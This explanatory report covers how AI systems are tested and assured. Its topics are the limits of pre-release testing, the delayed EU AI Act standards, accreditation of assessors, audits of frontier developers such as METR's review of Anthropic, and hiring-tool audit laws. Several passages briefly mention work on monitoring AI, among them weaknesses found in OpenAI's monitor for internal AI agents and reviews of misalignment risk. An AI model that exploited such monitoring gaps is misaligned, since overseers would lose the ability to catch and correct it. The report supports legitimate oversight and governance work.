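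A new version of a model can arrive before testers finish with the old one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a pharmacist who began reading 30,000 letters on the day Opus 4.5 came out would still have been reading when Opus 4.6 replaced it. Assessors also have limited capacity. METR warns that it may not publish measurements of a model until some time after its release, and may skip some releases entirely.

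Test evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because the software around it changes or people start to use it differently. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A hospital would then at least know when its certificate had run out, but it would also need a quick way to renew it, which is why many proposals rely on automated and continuous testing.

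### Why a mathematical proof is quick to check

These problems nearly disappear in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer program then checks that every step follows from the rules. The check often takes minutes, even if finding the proof took years. It works the same way whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and the proof remains valid if the model later changes. Nobody has to estimate a failure rate, because one valid proof covers every case to which the theorem applies.

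Formal proofs are quick to check because the text contains both the exact claim and all the evidence for it, so checking them requires no other facts about the world. The checker can be a fairly small program that experts examine once and then use for every proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But for that they only have to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

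Medicine lacks this property because the evidence comes from what later happens to the patient. The hospital may not learn for a year that the scan reader missed a tumour, and even then it can't be sure that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. In hiring, some of the evidence never exists, because an employer can see how the people it hired perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. People also disagree about what makes a good employee, so there is no exact claim to check.

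Computers can check only part of an engineer's work. They can prove that a bridge design satisfies a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the steel the builder received or the traffic in thirty years' time. Ordinary software is closer to mathematics. Automatic tests may run in seconds, but they cover only the cases their writers thought of.

Quick checking also helps developers, because training by reward is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Capability therefore tends to grow fastest where assurance is easiest. Assurance might keep pace with capability if people used AI only for proofs and code, but hospital staff write to patients with the same general-purpose models that developers train on mathematics and code.

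### Assurance without certainty

The arithmetic of rare failures seems to count equally against products already on sale. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26 per cent chance of revealing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000. Regulators approve drugs on such evidence anyway, then collect reports from doctors, restrict who may take a drug, and withdraw it if the reports are bad enough. Car makers likewise sell models with undiscovered rare faults and recall them later. On this view, critics of AI testing are asking for more certainty than any other industry has ever offered.

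Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish before release that self-driving cars are safe, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever developers do. They don't argue for keeping the cars off the road, because human drivers were killing about 32,000 Americans a year and keeping out a safer machine would also lead to deaths. They recommend simulations, pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. They also note that car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components, which would lower the formula's result from 275 million miles to about 64 million.

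Strigini's point about the RAND study holds only if there is no evidence besides failure-free driving. Other industries rarely rely on a single kind of evidence. A laboratory can test an air bag convincingly because the part is simple and engineers can define the conditions in which it must work. AI assessors have less supporting evidence because they can't yet inspect a model and explain why it behaves as it does. That weakens the comparison with other products, but assessors can still use the methods those industries use after a sale.

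Small tests still work well for AI systems. If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, an assessor can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or higher with 95% confidence. The *International AI Safety Report* says that current techniques can't yet reduce failures to the level many high-stakes settings require, so a small test would catch many unsuitable systems before a hospital bought them.

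Limiting a system's use also carries over, and it partly solves the problem of defining that use. The hospital can confine its chatbot to appointment letters, block its access to drug records and try it in one department first. It can also have a radiologist read every scan the scan reader marks. Human checks may weaken over time, however, because people tend to trust automated systems too much, which is known as automation bias.

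Monitoring works where failures show up soon and someone can see them. A hospital can count the letters that staff correct before sending. But it will learn about missed tumours late, and an employer may never learn which good candidates its software rejected. So monitoring is least informative in the fields where testing is hardest.

Recall depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw a faulty version within hours, far faster than any car maker could, although every customer who relies on it loses it at the same time. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. The safety of open-weight models therefore depends mostly on tests before release, despite the weaknesses of those tests.

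Learning from failures also requires the early ones to be small enough to bear. Most drug side effects and boiler explosions harmed a few people at a time, and reports accumulated until regulators or insurers could act on them. Errors in the hospital's letters and scans are similar. But if an AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the first failure that monitoring detects could be a catastrophe. The argument for learning from failures is therefore convincing for most ordinary uses of AI, but much weaker for the dangers that worry frontier developers most.

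## How technical standards are written and why those for AI are late

A hospital can make little use of an AI system's test results until somebody decides what result is good enough. In the European Union, standards committees largely make that decision. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relies on a set of technical standards that the European Commission wanted by April 2025. The standards bodies published the first one in July 2026, and most of the others are still drafts.

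### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated broad requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but sets no numerical limit on how many tumours scan-reading software may miss. A use is high-risk if it could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring as examples.

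The process starts when the European Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request lists the subjects to be covered and a deadline. The national bodies appoint experts to a committee, whose working groups write drafts and circulate them for comment until no serious objection remains. They aim for a text that rival companies, consumer groups and public authorities can all accept.

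A finished draft then goes to public enquiry, so that people outside the committee can object before the text is settled. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Members of the public comment through their national body, and CEN (2025) counted 31 with an online platform for this. The committee works through the comments, the national bodies formally vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.

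At this point companies can buy the standard, but it has no special legal force. The European Commission described the remaining steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials compare the standard with the law and with a checklist that includes, for example, whether its requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Parliament and member states can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

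Citation creates the presumption of conformity. A developer that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty, as far as the standard covers it. Developers don't have to use the standard. The company behind the hospital's scan reader could devise its own accuracy test, but it would have to justify every choice to show that the test satisfies the law, and an authority might disagree. If it followed a cited standard, it would only have to show that it ran the agreed test properly.

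The quality management standard, EN 18286, shows how long each stage can take.

| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Handling of comments and formal vote | To 11 June 2026 | 20 weeks |
| Preparation and publication | To 30 July 2026 | 7 weeks |

Drafting took about three-quarters of the 38 months, so shortening the enquiry or dropping the final vote would save a few months at most. Saving more time would require the committee to draft faster.

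### How the AI Act standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. The formal request for standards followed in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to The European Files, it covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The EU did not adopt the final text of the law until June 2024, so more than half of the 23 months allowed for the standards had passed before the committee knew exactly which requirements the standards had to support. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

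The committee missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that too, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. In September 2025 they postponed registering new AI projects that were not connected to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

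That was already too late for the law, whose main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

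The regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The hospital's scan reader is a medical device, so it probably falls into this second group.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard three days after the regulation took effect. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed the standard as published in July. The publisher's date is better evidence than the European Parliament's timeline, which puts publication in October, so the wait was 38 months rather than 41. It is less clear whether companies can rely on the standard yet. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry,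 marked it "not harmonized" when the formal vote closed in June, and neither CEN-CENELEC's announcement nor the Parliament's timeline reports a citation in the Official Journal.

In October 2026 the Parliament's researchers described all the other requested standards as still under development. The cybersecurity draft entered public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft on logging, the automatic record of what a system does, entered enquiry over 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. On these forecasts, both will miss the late 2026 target.

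The forecasts may be too pessimistic. When EN 18286 entered enquiry, its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, gave an expected publication date of the end of January 2027, but the standard was published six months earlier than that. The draft on risk management is further behind. Its public enquiry in Germany ended only on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the remaining stages take as long as they did for EN 18286, it will be published in mid-May 2027, leaving about six and a half months for the legal check, the citation and companies to adapt.

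The finished standard sets rules for how developers organise their work, keep documents and control a system over its lifetime, so it would be of limited help to the hospital. The draft standard on testing the accuracy of computer vision is closer to what a buyer of a scan reader needs, but it was still unfinished in July. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It instead referred developers to a code of practice, which creates no presumption of conformity.

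### Why the drafting took so long

The standards for AI are late partly because their deadline was short. The Commission allowed 23 months, while an international standard from ISO usually takes about three years. EN 18286 took 38 months, which was 15 months past its deadline but only slightly longer than ISO's usual time.

The committee also had little established practice to write down. When ASME published its boiler code in 1915, engineers had decades of inspection records and an insurer's building rules to draw on. Smith writes that the EU, by contrast, asked for AI standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". A committee can describe how to log a system's outputs, because software engineers already do that. It is much harder to specify how well a radiologist must be able to notice and correct an AI scan reader's mistakes, because researchers have not agreed how to measure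 this.

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI published in 2023, for the AI Act's quality management duty. This might have saved time, but the Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable, partly because risk has a different meaning in the act. In ISO's management standards, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act deals with harm to other people. A company could manage its commercial risks very well and still sell software that treats job applicants unfairly.

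Fundamental rights caused a further difficulty. Product standards usually deal with hazards such as heat, pressure or electric shock. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards writers. The consumer organisation BEUC went further in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), saying that standards should not define such rights at all. Engineers can agree on how to measure the difference in error rates between men and women, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political question that a committee working by consensus has no good way to settle.

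Consensus was also slow because so many people took part. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and also blames the limited resources of the standards bodies. Despite its size, the committee evidently had more trouble finding people to draft standards than finding members. CEN and CENELEC drew their emergency group from experts who were already active, and stopped new projects from competing for those experts' time.

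Late standards are common in Europe even where the technology is familiar. Smith's examples include cement, where the revision of the standard EN 197-1 has gone on for more than a decade. Medical device companies have waited for harmonised standards under newer EU laws, and meanwhile rely on standards that represent the state of the art. Radio equipment is the closest parallel to AI, because regulators added cybersecurity duties to an existing product law before any harmonised standard covered them. Until the EU recognised one in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment instead of checking their own products.

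These cases suggest that much of the delay would have happened with any ambitious request. Cement makers understand their product far better than anyone understands a large AI model, yet their standard is even later. But Smith picked the examples because they were late, so they can't be used to estimate how often European standards run late. Missing methods and disputes about rights are the causes most specific to AI, and they probably explain why the Commission found the early drafts inadequate as well as late.

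### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts on their committees, so taking part is easiest for people whose employers will cover years of meetings. This favours large companies. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

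The Commission disputed the charge of corporate control. In a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is limited evidence against the charge, because the count does not show who wrote the drafts, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot check the result, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

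The Commission also argued that the committee needs industry's technical knowledge. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI developer. To help balance industry's influence, it funds groups such as ANEC, which represents consumers in all kinds of standards work and receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the Commission. But the Commission conceded that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

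The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviews their work before approving it. Anjinho found no maladministration, but she made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

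The legal position on drafts is unsettled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Anjinho pointed out in April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission holds that drafts are not yet law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished documents. That objection is weaker for a list of names and employers, which would not replace sales of the standard. Publishing it would also add little to the committee's workload.

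### Whether the law should wait

The EU's legislators explained the postponement in the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out a law's purpose. In recital 2, they blamed late standards and member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In recital 40, reprinted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they added that keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs. Finished standards alone would not have made the law ready for August 2026, because some countries still lacked the authorities to enforce it.

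Companies complained that, without standards, each developer would have to guess what regulators would accept, and many would pay for tests and documents that a later standard made useless. The law firm Cooley describes legal uncertainty about how companies could show that they complied. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the same requirement differently. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which use AI for credit scoring, supported the delay.

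Critics of the delay focus on the people the law is supposed to protect. Suppose software wrongly rejects a job applicant in January 2027. Under the original timetable, the developer would already have had to manage the risk of bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Under the new one, those duties begin eleven months after the rejection. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but the Commission itself calls existing legislation insufficient for the problems AI may bring. The new dates also extend an exemption for systems already on the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

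Some companies may also have an incentive to delay the standards. They benefit from a later deadline and send experts to the committee, and the EU has now shown that it will move the deadline if the standards are late. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and the known causes are enough to explain why the standards are late. CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures while the August 2026 deadline still stood, which suggests that a fixed deadline puts useful pressure on them. But work continued after the Commission proposed postponing the deadline, and at least three more drafts have gone to public enquiry since then.

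Some critics object for the opposite reason. Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, the same complaints will return in December 2027, because the requirements will be much the same.

By July 2026 the EU had few good options. With no standard and some authorities not yet in place, enforcing every duty from August would have produced a lot of paperwork and uneven protection. But some duties depended on standards less than others. A developer can put a named person in charge of compliance and investigate complaints without a technical standard, whereas requiring an AI system that reads scans to be "accurate enough" means little until there is an agreed test. The EU could have started the simpler duties on time and postponed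 the rest, but it postponed them all together.

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. In recital 40, the legislators call on the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time. The Commission may write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards are inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. If the remaining standards are delayed again, the EU will face the same choice in late 2027.

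### When a standard comes too early

Publishing a standard quickly is also risky, because a poor standard can entrench bad practice. Suppose a hurried committee adopts a bias test that compares men with women but ignores age. Once the Commission cites that standard, a developer that passes the test gains the presumption of conformity for the part of the law the standard covers. It then has little reason to pay for a better test, and a competitor that does pay gains no legal advantage.

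The emergency measures of October 2025 make this more likely. If a draft passes the enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. An expert could therefore point out a flaw during the enquiry and see it published anyway. CEN-CENELEC say work on the next version will begin immediately after publication, but a revision can take a long time, as it did for the cement standard. EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote, since its catalogue entry records one.

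The Commission's legal check gives some protection, and officials have already criticised weak drafts. But they check whether a standard meets the law's requirements, and where nobody yet knows which method works best, they may have no better method to compare with the one in the standard.

The boiler engineers could wait for practice to settle, but waiting is not obviously safer for AI, because developers may replace their methods several times before a committee agrees that any of them is established. The risk of writing bad practice into a standard is smallest for duties such as record-keeping and greatest for specific tests and pass marks. A committee that has to publish tests early can limit the damage by giving them an expiry date.

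## Who checks the assessors: accreditation and audits of AI developers

A standard helps the hospital only if someone competent assesses the scan reader against it. The hospital's managers cannot easily judge that competence, because a consultancy that has never tested medical software can issue a certificate that looks as impressive as a good laboratory's. Older industries deal with this through accreditation, in which an official body examines the assessor. AI has few accredited assessors, and the most closely watched audits of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) take place outside the accreditation system.

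### How an assessor becomes accredited

A laboratory that wants recognition for testing medical software applies to its national accreditation body, which in Britain is UKAS. It lists the exact activities it wants UKAS to recognise, known as the scope. UKAS compares the laboratory's procedures with an international standard written for assessors, which for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. It checks whether the staff have the right training and whether anyone with a stake in the product could influence a result. Its experts then visit and watch the staff carry out real tests. The laboratory has to correct any faults they find, and somebody who took no part in the visit makes the final decision. UKAS returns regularly and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

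Accreditation counts only within its scope. If UKAS has accredited a laboratory to test the electrical safety of scanners, a hospital still doesn't know whether the laboratory can test the software that reads the scans. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS have no higher body above them. They examine one another and agree to recognise one another's work.

The public tends to assume that AI is checked more than it is. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

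### What an AI management certificate covers

So far, accredited assessment of AI has mostly meant certifying how companies manage it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and correct what goes wrong. A certifier first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

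The certifier needs accreditation too. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, covers everything from quality control to environmental management but has no requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds them, including what an audit team must know. Accreditors started before that standard came out. Six months earlier, in January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, a firm accredited by the American body ANAB, had certified the company to ISO/IEC 42001. In Britain, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for the same kind of certificate in September 2025.

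Such a certificate would show the hospital that the scan reader's developer has a process for choosing tests and acting on the results, but not how often the scan reader misses tumours. The certifier does not have to run the model, and the developer can release a new model under the same certificate. Two companies can hold identical certificates while accepting very different levels of risk, because each sets its own objectives. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the link between good process and good systems was tenuous, since a company can meet a process standard with superficial effort.

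### Assessors for the EU's AI Act

In EU law, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out legally required assessments. States often rely on accreditation when choosing these bodies. The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one authority to designate and supervise notified bodies, and at least one to police the market. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025, and delays in setting them up were one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

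Most high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. The developer of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers may assess its own product. An outside assessor is required mainly for products that already needed one under another law, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. A developer can assess its own biometric system if it applies harmonised standards in full, but those standards are late, and until they exist it must go to a notified body.

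The hospital's scan reader will probably depend on the notified bodies for medical devices, which have been short of capacity before. The EU adopted new device rules in 2017 and made every notified body apply again. When the rules took effect four years later, authorities had approved only about 20. In 2023 the EU moved the deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because the bodies could not finish the work in time, even though they already knew how to assess medical devices. For AI they will also need people who can judge training data and test results, and developers and AI auditors want to hire the same people.

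### Britain's plan to certify people first

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certification or registration of individual assessors, certification of particular procedures such as bias audits, and accreditation of whole firms. More than 524 companies were active in the British market. Assessors could obtain various certificates, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

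The government judged the second and third options premature. Assurance firms do such different things that one set of requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist for accredited firms to certify against. Certifying a procedure could also imply that experts agree on it when they do not, and a firm might then be reluctant to change its method as practice improved. Approval also takes time. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms gave up because of the cost. If a bias audit took that long to certify, METR's time horizon for the best models would double about two or three times in the meantime.

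That left certifying people, and the government thought even this needed groundwork before anyone set up a regulated profession. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information assessors need from clients. Certification could start only after that first year's work, so in 2026 a hospital choosing an AI tool to read scans could not look for a registered AI auditor. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

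Groves and colleagues had examined this option two months before the roadmap came out. They interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Nearly all favoured some kind of accreditation or certification, and they broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about who should award the certificates, and many proposed their own organisation. Groups such as BABL AI and ForHumanity already certify auditors through their own courses, but one interviewee said that while some existing certificates "actually imply some capability", it is "hard to know which".

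Skilled assessors may also see no reason to sit an exam, and if they stay away, a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner. Deciding what the exam should cover is a harder problem, because questions about testing one kind of model go out of date with that kind of model, while questions general enough to last may prove very little. A general certificate could also do harm if it led an assessor with no medical background to approve a system for use on patients. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would help with this last problem but would mean more exams to keep up to date. The study is small and several interviewees had a stake in selling certification, so their support for it is weak evidence and their doubts are more persuasive.

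### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

Even a certified assessor would know little about a frontier developer without access to the company's internal records. Much of the risk may come from unreleased models that the company uses internally and from decisions it never makes public. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They also want auditors to state how much confidence each audit supports, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this.

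| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a particular system, with limited inside information | Much of what the company says about the system and about its wider practices |
| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says, though still that it is not hiding anything important |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Fewer assumptions, but deception remains possible |
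| 4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Nothing that would change the conclusion |

Level 1 describes the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. They write that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An auditor may want to know whether a company has secretly trained a dangerous model. At level 2, the auditor can ask for a list of training runs and question the people who ran them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to show that the list is complete, which means accounting for the company's computing power over the whole period without relying on logs the company could have edited. Companies would have to allow this without exposing secrets that rivals or spies could use. Brundage and colleagues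 suggest that AI could help by analysing material too sensitive for auditors to read and reporting only the result, but the auditor would then have to trust that AI system, which would itself need testing. Brundage and colleagues call for a research programme and early trials at the companies closest to the frontier.

### METR's audit of Anthropic

A recent case comes close to level 2. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

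Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the estimate, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they worked from records and conversations, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR therefore took Anthropic's benchmark scores largely on trust.

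Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On a composite index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The published numbers therefore support some acceleration but do not establish that the rate doubled. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Readers cannot see the evidence behind that guess, or behind much of METR's confidence in its main estimate, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

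METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact anything not already public. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, because if publishing a training method would speed up every rival, an audit meant to reduce risk could increase it. But a company can describe almost any embarrassing detail of its research as useful to competitors, and here Anthropic itself decided what to redact. A regulator or a second auditor with access to the full text could check whether the redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes receive unredacted reports.

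In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Even with the redactions, the public learned that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, Brinsa reports. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public sentence was accurate, but it obscured how close the estimate was to 2, and a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's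 own early warning threshold.

Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this and had no power to insist that the examination continue. A member of the team also had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will recur because experts in frontier AI are scarce and the companies are the obvious employers for them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction.

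METR's terms improved over the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had relied only on the company's written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. By November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR had sole control of its conclusions.

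Eleven weeks is also less than the time METR's time horizon takes to double, so an audit can keep up with the models far better than a standards committee can. In a separate exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Accredited inspections routinely include a follow-up on repairs, but a one-off audit includes one only if that is agreed in advance.

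### Audit duties without an audit profession

Anthropic invited METR in, whereas New York City made audits compulsory before there was a recognised profession to do them. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online.

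The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing the share of its applicants whom the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 of 200 men and 24 of 200 women, the rates are 20 and 12 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The law defines independence mainly by excluding anyone who helped build or use the tool or has a financial interest in the companies involved, but it does not require auditors to be accredited.

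For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that description. An employer with an unflattering audit could conclude that the law did not cover its tool. Researchers could not tell from outside whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or was not covered by it.

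The city did little to find out which was which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The main problem in New York was therefore that employers could decide the law did not apply to them and hardly anyone checked, rather than a shortage of auditors or a difficult test.

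Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 it requires audits of frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This revenue threshold makes it much harder for a company to decide privately that it is exempt. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

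The Illinois act calls for "an independent third party" to carry out a yearly compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins. This could be a nonprofit such as METR, an accounting firm or a consultancy, but developers have no accredited profession to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the field to create an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. The audits are due to start about eighteen months after the law's signing.

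Auditors assess a developer largely against commitments it wrote itself. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and must then comply with it (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results to the people it named. A developer that promises little in its framework can pass easily. Developers even have some incentive to promise less, since an auditor could find a breach of any specific commitment. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, the higher penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

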